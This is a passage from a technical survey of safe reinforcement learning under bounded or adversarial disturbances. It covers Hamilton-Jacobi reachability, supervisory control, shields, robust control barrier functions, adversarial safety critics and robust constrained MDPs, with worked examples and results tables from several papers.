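Reachability methods usually let the environment respond to the agent's current action. In *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), the controller has access only to the state, while the environment also has access to the current control input. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) uses the same order and adds that the disturbance may not anticipate future control. Bansal and colleagues call this an "instantaneous informational advantage". The disturbance need not react to the agent in reality, as with worst-case rain. The guarantee only has to cover whichever permitted disturbance is worst for the chosen action.

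This is the cautious order, so a state that is safe under it is also safe under the other two. It can be too cautious when the agent can see a reactive variable's move in advance. If a driver always signals before changing lanes, and the agent has time to respond, the agent should choose second in the model. With the usual order, the lane example has no safe state, even though an agent that could see the signal would never collide.

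### Events that a supervisor cannot disable

Supervisory control, the field that uses the term "uncontrollable event", studies how to make systems that change through discrete events meet a specification. In its standard form, the Ramadge–Wonham framework, a supervisor watches the events. It can disable controllable events but must leave every uncontrollable one enabled (*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, 2026).

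Let K be the set of permitted event sequences and pre(K) the set of all their beginnings, including the complete sequences. Let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events, and L(G) the set of sequences that the system G can produce. K is controllable if:

pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ pre(K)

The left-hand side contains every sequence that can occur and consists of a permitted beginning followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition requires these sequences to be permitted beginnings too, so that no uncontrollable event leads out of the permitted behavior. If K is not empty and the supervisor observes every event, it can enforce exactly K if and only if this condition holds. If the supervisor cannot observe some events, K must also be observable, which roughly means that the supervisor never has to make different decisions after histories it cannot tell apart.

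*Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a robot that travels from location 0 to a goal at location 7, where location 6 is dangerous. One permitted route goes through locations 1 and 4, but at location 4 an uncontrollable disturbance can push the robot into location 6. The specification forbids that push, but no supervisor can prevent it, so the specification is not controllable.

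The remedy is again to remove losing states, as in the reservoir example. Location 6 is unsafe. Location 4 is also losing, because the supervisor cannot disable a disturbance that pushes the robot from 4 to 6. Location 1 remains safe as long as the supervisor disables the move to 4. The supervisor also disables a move from 1 to 3, which the specification does not permit. Two routes to the goal remain. One avoids location 1, and the other passes through it and relies on a disturbance to push the robot from 1 to 5, from which it can move to the goal.

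This kind of guarantee does not ensure that the robot reaches the goal. A supervisor can disable events but cannot make them happen, so a robot at location 1 must now wait for a push. It is safe there, and the goal is still reachable, but the push may never come. A learning agent that chooses among the enabled moves can at least learn to prefer the route that avoids the wait.

A specification that is not controllable still has a single largest controllable part, though it may be empty, because combining two controllable parts gives another controllable part. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* applies this idea to two robots that share a buffer with room for one part. The first robot must deliver each part to the buffer within five steps of picking it up. The second robot empties the buffer but may break down. If the first robot picks up a part while the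 buffer is full, a breakdown of the second can make the first miss its deadline. The corrected rule is to pick up a part only when the buffer is empty, and a designer can work this out before training.

The same paper explains why the model has to include the breakdown as an explicit event. Transition probabilities are enough to optimise an average, but not to guarantee a rule that must hold after every possible sequence of events.

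### How a shield blocks actions

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes in advance from a specification and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Their construction has three steps:

1. Combine the specification and the model into a game between the agent and the environment, with finitely many states.
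2. Find the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid every unsafe state for ever.
3. In each state, allow exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The winning region is the robust safe set of the game, and the program finds it by repeatedly removing losing states. A shield can use this set in two ways while the agent runs. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

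Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, but must wait at least three seconds between changes. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The agent controls neither rate exactly. The game has 602 states, and most of them are winning.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, because an open valve can add 6 litres before the agent is able to close it, and 93 + 6 = 99. A one-step check would let the agent open the valve at level 95, because the level a second later would be at most 97, but the tank could then fill before the agent was able to close the valve. The lower limit works the same way. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches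 4.

The tank has a large safe set because, once the waiting time is over, the agent can always stop the level from falling by opening the valve or from rising by closing it. With the valve open, at least 1 litre a second comes in and at most 1 goes out.

Published games differ in how they write the order of moves. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the environment moves first, but its move is only the current observation. The next observation arrives after the agent has acted, so the shield must allow for every possible next observation, as the recursion does. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), the winning strategy also belongs to the player who moves second. Anyone who adapts such a game should check that the second player actually has the information that the game gives it.

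Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation of the specification. The model can be coarse, because it only has to describe what matters for safety, but it must include everything the real environment can do. If the tank's users drew off 2 litres a second, more than the model allows, the guarantee would no longer apply.

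A shield can also help the agent learn its task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one on a small grid where an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield assumed the worst possible adversary and allowed no risk of being caught. Without it, the agent never learned to avoid the adversary and earned little reward. Small grids suit shields because a program can work out every possible chase in advance.

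### A test with bounded disturbances

An exact calculation is rarely possible for larger systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead starts from a simple backup controller and a region where that controller can keep the system indefinitely despite bounded disturbances. This region is usually much smaller than the full robust safe set. Before each action, the shield uses a learned model to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. If the predicted range of states satisfies the constraints at every step and ends inside the region, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

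Goodall compared this shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. At the end of training, the shielded agent had an estimated safety probability of 1.000 on all ten. Four of the tasks show how the results varied, with the average return followed by the safety probability:

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
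| Reach a target on a road with a speed limit | 23.0 (1.000) | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Hop forward without falling | 1000 (1.000) | 1005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

On the road task, the shielded agent stayed safe without losing reward, but on the pole-balancing task it earned a fifth as much reward as CPO. The hopping result is little evidence about learning, because the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The backup controller earned all the reward by keeping the robot upright.

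Goodall acknowledges that the comparison favours the shield in one respect, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller or safe region to start from. The shielded agent also violated constraints early in training, before its model was accurate. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the measured results, with lower bounds on the safety probability between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the task. It also assumes that the learned model is well calibrated and that prediction errors are close to Gaussian.

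### What the guarantee costs

The standard way to compute V is to divide the state space into a grid and apply the recursion at every point. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Each uncontrolled variable in the state also multiplies the number of points by 100. If a robot with three variables of its own moves among five pedestrians with two position coordinates each, the state has 13 variables and the grid needs 10²⁶ points, even without the pedestrians' speeds.

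Bansal and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation required. Splitting a system into smaller, overlapping parts made it possible to compute reachable sets for a drone model with ten variables. For traffic between drones, designers can organise flights into lanes and platoons, so that conflicts among more than two aircraft are rare and checking pairs is enough. Pairwise checks may not be enough around pedestrians, who do not keep to lanes, because a move that avoids one person may lead to a collision with another. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, but the safety guarantee does not automatically hold for an approximation.

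Another shortcut is to treat some state variables as disturbances. The grid then has fewer dimensions, and the result is conservative because the calculation assumes that those variables can take their worst values at any moment. For some problems it is too conservative. In the reservoir example, the state includes how long the current storm has lasted. If a designer drops that variable and treats each day's weather as a separate disturbance, the model allows a storm every day, and no water level counts as safe.

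These calculations also assume that the agent knows the state exactly, but it often knows the uncontrolled part least accurately. A robot, for example, can usually measure its own joints far better than a stranger's position. Paudel and Borquez therefore treat unexpected measurements as another bounded disturbance, and they enlarge the unsafe set when the estimate is uncertain. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the filter treated the estimate as exact. But the uncertainty becomes part of the state, so estimating n variables adds n(n + 1)/2 dimensions, or ten for four variables. The guarantee also applies to each moment separately, so a 99% chance of being safe at any moment does not amount to a 99% chance of being safe throughout a run.

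Wide bounds on the disturbance make the agent more cautious even when some states remain safe. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, measured this on a small drone flying through a narrowing canyon in a laboratory. Air reflected from the walls disturbed the flight more as the canyon narrowed. A shield checked each action that a learning controller proposed, and a conventional controller took over when the shield rejected one. With fixed worst-case bounds on the disturbance, the shield classified an average of 24.99% of actions in the canyon as safe over five flights. With bounds it learned during the flight, it classified an average of 63.1% as safe, also over five flights.

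These percentages measure how often the learning controller was allowed to act, not how safe the flights were. The learned bounds extend three standard deviations either side of the predicted average, which leaves out about 0.27% of values even if the disturbance is exactly Gaussian and the estimates are perfect. At the drone's 50 time steps a second, that is about one value every seven seconds in each direction of motion. A value outside the bounds need not cause a crash, but the formal guarantee does not cover it. Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle a person abruptly pushing the drone.

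## Learning worst-case safety by training against an adversary

The grid method from the previous section would need 10⁷² points for a robot with 36 state variables, which is far too many to calculate V exactly. Reinforcement learning can estimate V from simulated experience by training three neural networks together. One chooses the agent's actions. Another, the adversary, chooses disturbances within stated bounds. The third, the critic, estimates the worst safety margin that will follow. Training adjusts the first network to raise this estimate and the adversary to lower it.

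The adversary replaces the minimum over d in the recursion for V. If it fails to produce a dangerous disturbance, the critic's estimate will be too high, and an unsafe state may appear safe.

### One round of training

The critic's output Q(x, u, d) estimates the worst margin from now on if the agent takes action u in state x and the disturbance is d. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, train the networks by repeating four steps:

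1. Run the simulator with the action and disturbance that the two networks choose. Store the state, action, disturbance, margin and next state.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps and calculate a target y for each one, using the action u′ and disturbance d′ that the networks would now choose in the next state x′.
3. Adjust the critic to bring Q(x, u, d) closer to y.
4. Adjust the action network to raise Q and the adversary to lower it.

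The target is:

y = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), Q(x′, u′, d′) }

A slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the value of Q in this formula, so the target does not shift with every adjustment.

This target takes a minimum, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Suppose the reservoir has 10 units of room today and the critic predicts an overflow of 2 units later. The minimum of 10 and −2 is −2, so with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−2) = −1.88, which is negative despite the room available today. Over many rounds, the negative values spread back to earlier states.

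The original recursion can have more than one solution, and the discount factor γ ensures that there is only one. It also makes the result slightly optimistic. The formula mixes the minimum with h(x), which is never smaller than the minimum, so the discounted value is never below the true one. In the reservoir example, the highest safe level at the start of a storm is 82, but the discounted calculation gives about 82.4 with γ = 0.99 and about 85.4 with γ = 0.9. Li and colleagues prove that this error disappears as γ approaches 1, and they assume that γ is close enough to 1.

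### What the convergence proof assumes

These networks approximate an exact procedure called policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the worst margin that the current policy can suffer in each state, against every possible disturbance. The second changes the policy to choose, in each state, the action whose worst outcome is best. Writing Vₖ for the values of the policy in round k, Li and colleagues prove that:

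Vₖ ≤ Vₖ₊₁ ≤ V

The estimated safe set therefore never shrinks between rounds, and it converges to the full robust safe set. Stopping early gives a set that is too small but contains no unsafe states, apart from the small error due to discounting.

The proof assumes finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and an exact solution to the first step in every round. Neural networks meet neither condition when the state is continuous. They also lose the protection against errors from stopping early, because an adversary that has not yet found the worst disturbance makes the learned safe set too large.

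Li and colleagues checked their networks on a problem with a known answer. A point moves along a line, and its position and speed must both stay between −2 and 2. The agent can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit, and the disturbance can add up to 0.5 units in either direction. At speed 1, the point needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without a disturbance, but a distance of 1 if the disturbance works against the brakes. The last safe position at that speed is therefore 1.5 without the disturbance and 1.0 with it. The learned boundaries closely matched the true ones in both cases. However, the problem has only two state variables, so it is also easy to solve on a grid.

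This procedure produces a policy that stays as far from the limits as it can, which is rarely the best way to earn reward. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate task policy for reward, with the critic as a constraint. They tested it on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone, with disturbances up to half as strong as the controls. The trained policy never violated the constraints against the learned adversary, while two methods that did not account for disturbances during training committed many violations. The new method still violated the constraints considerably during training, so they recommend training only in a simulator.

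A weakness of this method is that good states can offset bad ones, as with a CMDP budget, because it applies the constraint using a single Lagrange multiplier and the average of Q over sampled states.

### Separate adversaries for safety and reward

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li and colleagues use an additional network to give each state its own multiplier. They also train two adversaries, because the disturbance that most threatens safety may not be the one that most reduces reward. For example, a headwind delays a delivery drone, while a gust from the side may push it into a wall.

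The method, called DRAC, trains a safety policy and a task policy together. The safety policy seeks the highest worst-case margin, and its values define the current estimate of the robust safe set. What the task policy should do depends on whether the state is in that set:

- Inside the set, it seeks the highest reward against the performance adversary, using only actions that keep the state in the set against the safety adversary.
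- Outside the set, it copies the safety policy, because a violation may be unavoidable and the best remaining aim is to limit it.

In the neural version, the multiplier enforces this rule. The multiplier for a state outside the set would rise without limit, as it did for the reservoir that could not meet its budget, so the designer caps it at a value where the safety term outweighs reward.

Li and colleagues say that finding the safe set first and training for reward afterwards works well when a program can list every state. But with neural networks, the critic would learn from the states that the safety policy visits, and could be inaccurate in the different states that the task policy visits later.

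They prove that both policies converge to the best possible ones, again assuming finitely many states and actions and exact calculations. The proof also assumes that at least one state is safe and that the state, action and disturbance together determine the next state.

The neural version was tested on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over five training runs per task, only DRAC and a simpler version trained without the performance adversary stayed safe whether they faced no adversary, a safety adversary or a performance adversary. DRAC earned considerably more reward than the simpler version. Another method, trained only against an adversary that reduced reward, violated the constraints heavily even with no disturbance. This suggests that training against an adversary is not enough if the agent does not learn a safety value.

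In both papers, the test disturbances came from the new method's own adversaries. These adversaries take only the state as input, whereas the recursion lets the environment respond to the action. In the two-lane example, if the safety policy would go left, the adversary learns to put the hazard on the left. The critic may then rate a task policy that goes right as safe, although an environment that responds to the action could put the hazard there too.

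### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

A switching filter, which hands control to a backup policy as some of the shields above do, intervenes only when the next action could leave the safe set. A small error in V can then leave too little time to recover. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, instead limit how much of the margin the agent may use up in one step. Control engineers call a function that serves this purpose a control barrier function. At each step, the filter solves:

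minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

Here u_task is the action that the task policy proposes. The designer chooses β, an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. If β(r) = 0.9r, for example, the worst-case margin can fall by at most 10% per step. The filter has the same form as the one-step projection described earlier, but Q accounts for the whole future.

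The reservoir shows the effect of β. The table gives the smallest release that each condition accepts on a day when a storm may begin:

| Level | V | Stay in the safe set | β(r) = 0.5r | β(r) = 0.9r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 80 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 82 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With β(r) = 0.9r, the operator starts to release water much earlier, and the required release changes little as the level rises. However, the operator gives up more water when no storm arrives.

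If V and Q are exact, the filter always has a solution when it starts in the robust safe set. The safest action has a worst-case value of V(x), which is at least β(V(x)), so it meets the condition. Any action that meets the condition leads to a state where V is zero or more, so the same argument applies there. The method needs only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state, action and disturbance, not the equations of motion, but the designer must still set the bounds on the disturbance.

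The neural version is an approximation because searching over every disturbance for each candidate action would take too long. Instead, an adversary network takes the state and action as input and outputs a single disturbance, and the filter checks whether Q for that disturbance is at least β(V(x)).

An adversary trained against one controller may respond poorly to other actions, which the filter might choose. Oh and colleagues therefore train the adversary further against controllers saved from several training runs. Their guarantee for this version is local. It assumes that no small change to the adversary's parameters would lower Q, and it covers the disturbances that such slightly changed adversaries would choose. A very different disturbance could still be worse, and the guarantee does not correct errors in the critic.

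The first test was a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright, which is simple enough to solve on a grid. The learned safe set nearly matched the grid solution and was much larger than two hand-designed alternatives. By the equations of motion, the agent can keep the pendulum within the limit if it passes through upright at up to about 3 radians per second. One hand-designed barrier allows only speeds up to about 1 radian per second there, and the other, a heuristic from earlier work, only up to 0.5.

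Oh and colleagues then started 20 runs near the edge of each safe set. They calculated the worst disturbance for each filter numerically, so the result did not depend on the learned adversary. Every run stayed safe, including those with the heuristic, which is not a valid barrier once the control force is limited. Twenty safe runs are therefore weak evidence that a barrier is valid.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push its torso at any point and in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons. The robot failed if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the new filter, 38% with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. The switching filter also alternated rapidly between the two policies, which often stopped the robot from making progress.

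Even with fifty safe trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The test also favoured the new filter, because the pushes came from the same adversary network that the filter uses in its check. So the test could not reveal dangerous pushes that this network misses.

### Disturbances inside a world model

The methods described so far require a designer to specify the disturbance, such as a force of up to 50 newtons. This is difficult when a robot learns from camera images. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg correctly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot can see.

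Their robot uses a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next. It represents the scene as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and none of these numbers need correspond to mass or friction. But the model predicts a range of possible next states, and that range reflects the effects of the hidden factors. Seo and Bajcsy therefore let the adversary change the prediction itself, within two limits:

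- The changed prediction must stay close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions.
- The states it predicts must resemble those in the training data.

The second limit is necessary because a world model can predict scenes that are physically impossible, and an adversary would learn to produce them.

The method uses held-out recordings to decide how strict the limits are. For the first limit, it finds the largest gap between prediction and outcome in each recording, then sets the limit to cover a chosen share of the recordings, such as 99%. This technique, called conformal prediction, ensures that a new run stays within the limit from start to finish with at least that probability, if the run is statistically similar to the recordings. A filter may weaken that assumption because it changes the robot's actions, which may lead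 to situations that are rare in the recordings.

At run time, the filter checks whether the critic's value for the current latent state and proposed action is positive. If it is, the robot takes the action, and otherwise a safety policy takes over. The check does not include a disturbance, because the critic learned its values while the adversary was active. The method, called LUCID, can also work without a safety policy. The robot then considers several action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with the adversary active, and chooses the best.

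Seo and Bajcsy first tested the filter on a simulated car whose true safe set they could calculate. The car had to avoid a circular area while a disturbance pushed it off course. They compared the filter with others that used the same world model but judged an action by the average prediction, the worst of ten sampled predictions, or the average of the worst 5% of predictions.

| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Failure rate |
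|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten samples | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

LUCID had the lowest failure rate, but it still classified about one unsafe state in 15 as safe. The results also depended heavily on the first limit. When Seo and Bajcsy halved it, the filter classified 27.1% of unsafe states as safe, and when they doubled it, the filter classified 73.3% of safe states as unsafe. Removing the second limit had a similar effect to doubling the first, with 75.9% of safe states classified as unsafe.

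In a harder simulation that used camera images, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid onto a third, while the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. Each filter supervised two task policies, one trained on rewards and one trained to imitate successful runs, for 2,000 attempts each. Some attempts ran out of time, so the success and failure rates do not add up to 100%.

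| Filter | Reward-trained policy: success / failure | Imitation policy: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
| Worst of several samples | 46% / 50% | 46% / 48% |
| Average of the worst 10% | 39% / 48% | 13% / 19% |
| Adversary without the second limit | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| LUCID | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

With the imitation policy, two other filters had lower failure rates than LUCID, but mainly because the robot rarely finished the task under them. A good result therefore needs both few failures and many successes.

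Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. With the LUCID filter, 77 of the runs avoided failure under all 20 combinations, compared with 10 without it. The filter reduced the overall failure rate from 47% to 11%, mostly by turning failures into unfinished attempts, and the success rate barely changed, from 33% to 34%.

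LUCID helped even when the blocks' physical properties were fixed. With the reward-trained policy, its failure rate was 18%, compared with 39% for the filter based on average predictions. The remaining uncertainty came from details the cameras could not show and from errors in the world model, so training against an adversary protected against these as well as against changes in the environment.

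On the real egg-serving robot, the safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Choosing among action sequences raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

The statistical guarantee covers only whether real transitions fall within the limits. It does not ensure that the adversary finds the worst prediction within those limits or that the critic is accurate. The critic also learns the average value over each changed prediction, so a rare bad outcome may have little effect on that average.

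### Finding out what the adversary missed

One way to test a learned adversary is to calculate a strong disturbance by other means. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated drone with 12 state variables in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*. They solved the reachability problem for the six variables that describe the drone's rotation and used the solutions to generate disturbances. Their method, HJARL, trains a policy against these disturbances, which grow stronger as training proceeds. They compared HJARL with baselines including PPO, which trains without an adversary; RARL, which trains against one learned adversary; and RAP, which trains against several.

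The drone could fly for up to 1,000 steps. The average number of steps before it crashed or reached this limit was:

| Method | Calculated disturbances | Random disturbances | Constant disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJARL | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| PPO | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| RARL | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| RAP | 257 | 802 | 675 |

The policies trained with learned adversaries did no better than PPO against the calculated disturbances. Hu and colleagues suggest that RARL's adversary may have become too specialised or stopped at a poor solution. HJARL had an advantage in this column because it had trained on the same kind of disturbance. Each average comes from only 30 episodes, and the standard deviations in this column are above 400. All four methods trained for reward, so the comparison is better evidence about learned adversaries than about safety critics.

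Training may also fail to settle. Suppose that the value is u × d, where the agent raises it by changing u and the adversary lowers it by changing d. With a step size η, both update at once:

u ← u + ηd and d ← d − ηu

The balanced solution is u = d = 0, but each update multiplies u² + d² by 1 + η². The two players circle that solution and move steadily away from it. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% over 100 updates. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that adversarial training of this type is not guaranteed to converge, even for linear systems with quadratic costs.

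Both 2026 methods update the adversary faster than the agent, so that it stays close to the best response. Oh and colleagues cite a proof that this leads to a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve by making a small change, though either may still have a much better response elsewhere. Updating the adversary faster does not help in the example above, where the players spiral outwards at any pair of step sizes.

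Even after training settles, the set where the critic's value is zero only estimates the safe boundary. The most direct check is to compare it with an exact solution, as the papers did for the moving point, the pendulum and the simulated car. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison for a chase between two simulated robots, with four state variables. HJARL's critic closely matched the calculated boundary between the positions where each robot could win, but the critics of the other two adversarial methods did not.

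They then ran the chase with real robots, playing seven games for each method and type of attacker. Every game started from a position where, according to the calculation, a perfect defender always wins. HJARL's defender won six games against a computer-controlled attacker and four against one steered by a person. RARL's won four and two, and RAP's won five and three. Seven games are too few to rank the methods, but the losses show that a trained policy can lose from a position that is winnable in theory. Differences between the real robots and the model may explain some of the losses.

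For larger systems there is no exact boundary to compare with. Oh and colleagues recommend statistical calibration after training, or simulating the contest between agent and adversary faster than real time while the robot operates. Such a simulation can catch the critic's errors on disturbances the adversary produces, but finding other disturbances requires an independent source, such as a separately trained adversary or measurements from the real system.

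## Keeping cost budgets under uncertain or hostile dynamics

The adversaries in the previous section searched for a single bad moment, but a CMDP budget limits average cost, which depends on probabilities the designer may not know. In the earlier example of storms that exceed the gates' capacity, some policy could meet a budget of 0.10 if such storms occurred in 10% of episodes, but no policy could if they occurred in 40%.

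### Meeting a budget under every model

A robust constrained Markov decision process (robust CMDP) requires the policy to meet the budget under every transition model P in a stated set:

maximise over π the value of min over P of J_r(π, P)

subject to max over P of J_c(π, P) ≤ ξ

Suppose storms occur in 10% to 30% of episodes. In the worst case, 30%, the lowest achievable cost is 0.09. A budget of 0.10 then leaves only 0.01 for calm episodes, so the agent can let at most about 1.4% of them overflow. The limit was 7.8% under an ordinary budget of 0.10 set for storms in 10% of episodes. The robust budget therefore makes the agent more careful in calm weather. If the range extends to 40%, no policy can meet the budget throughout it.

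The set usually surrounds a nominal model, such as a simulator, and contains every model within a fixed distance of it. Most methods also assume the set is rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for another. If the chance of a storm in each month is between 10% and 30%, a rectangular set includes a year with a 30% chance in every month, even if no real year is that bad. This assumption can make policies too cautious, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. Without any such structure, however, even calculating a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

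### Fixed sets and opponents

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, 2026) argue that a fixed set of models is inadequate when someone in the environment responds to the agent. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers' reactions depend on how aggressively it merges. They replace the set with an opponent, whose policy π̄ chooses a move ā in each state. The agent must meet its constraint against every policy the opponent might use.

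The two formulations are closer than this argument suggests. An opponent's policy and the dynamics together determine the transition probabilities, so a set of opponent policies defines a set of models. A robust CMDP also evaluates each agent policy under the worst model for that policy, so the worst case already depends on what the agent does. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the choice of model as a move in a game, but notes that the standard minimax theorems, which would make the order of moves irrelevant, do not directly apply.

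The practical difference is which models the set contains. If the average driver blocks 5% of merges and the set allows this probability to change by up to 10 percentage points, the set includes drivers who block 15% of merges but not a driver who always blocks. If the designer instead lists the moves open to the driver, the set also includes one who always blocks. However, the opponent's policy in Ganguly and colleagues' model depends only on the current state, so it can represent a driver who retaliates for an earlier manoeuvre only if the state records that manoeuvre.

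### How one adversary can hide a violation

The worst case for reward may differ from the worst case for safety. Suppose that a policy could face either of two scenarios, and that its safety utility, a score for safe behaviour, must be at least 0.5 in both:

| Scenario | Reward | Utility | Reward + utility | Reward − 10 × shortfall in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

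The policy's worst reward is 0, in scenario A. Its worst utility is also 0, in scenario B, so it fails the constraint. But a single adversary that minimises reward plus utility (a multiplier λ of 1) gets a total of 1 in both scenarios. It may therefore select A, which would hide the failure.

Changing λ does not reliably solve the problem. The weighted sum is λ in A and 1 in B, so the adversary chooses A whenever λ is below 1. The measured utility is then 1, which exceeds the requirement, so the ordinary Lagrangian update lowers λ further. If λ starts above 1, the adversary chooses B and the update raises λ. Whether training detects the failure therefore depends on λ's initial value.

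A rectified penalty counts only the shortfall, so the surplus utility in A no longer affects the score. With a weight of 10, the adversary chooses B, where the score is 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4, over A, where it is 0. The weight must be above 2 to expose the failure. With a weight of 1, for example, the scores are 0 in A and 0.5 in B, so the adversary chooses A and hides the failure again.

More generally, if rewards range from 0 to R and the weight is λ, the shortfall the adversary finds might be up to R/λ smaller than the largest one. No difference in reward could offset a bigger gap. The adversary still does not find the worst reward, which is 0 in A. Finding both worst cases exactly takes two searches, which is why DRAC has two adversaries.

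### Why strong duality fails

An ordinary CMDP has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly under budget. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-state example that a robust CMDP can have a gap even when such a policy exists.

The example could describe a machine that is either producing, which earns 1 unit of reward per step, or undergoing inspection, which earns 1 unit of utility. Production always resumes after an inspection. While the machine is producing, the agent can request an inspection, which then takes place at the next step with a probability between 25% and 75%. Let p be the probability that the agent makes a request. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worst-case totals are:

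reward = 16 / (8 + 3p)

utility = 2p / (8 + p)

If the required utility is 1/9, or about 0.111, the best compliant value of p is 8/17:

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never request an inspection | 2.000 | 0 |
| Request one with probability 8/17 | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| Always request one | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The Lagrangian score is reward + λ(utility − 1/9). At λ ≈ 2.45, never requesting an inspection and always requesting one tie at 1.727, while the compliant policy scores 1.700. No other λ gives a lower maximum score, so the duality gap is about 0.027. Never requesting is optimal for smaller λ and always requesting is optimal for larger λ, so no multiplier makes the compliant policy optimal.

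The gap arises because reward and utility have their worst cases under different models. Reward is lowest if 75% of requests lead to an inspection, and utility is lowest if only 25% do. Every step earns either reward or utility, so if the probability were known, the two would always add up to 2 and the gap would disappear. Ma and colleagues point out that a gap does not by itself prevent a Lagrangian algorithm from converging to a good policy, but it removes the usual reason to expect convergence.

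### Restoring duality with a lottery over policies

The gap also disappears if the agent can choose between whole policies at random. Suppose it tosses a coin before each run and then either never or always requests inspections. Its worst-case reward is 1.727, the average of 2.000 and 1.455, and its worst-case utility is 0.111. This matches the best Lagrangian score and satisfies the constraint.

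The agent must toss the coin once, before the run. If it tosses a new coin at every step, p is 0.5 and the reward falls to 1.684. Averaging the action probabilities of several trained policies is therefore different from choosing one of them at random.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used a class of randomised policies to recover duality, but they gave no bound on the number of iterations. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that this class is an ensemble of the policies learned so far, so it grows during training. Ganguly and Ghosh later studied robust CMDPs with a finite set of policies.

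A lottery may be unsuitable for safety even when it satisfies the budget, because the machine would never be inspected in half of the runs.

### Searching for the highest achievable reward

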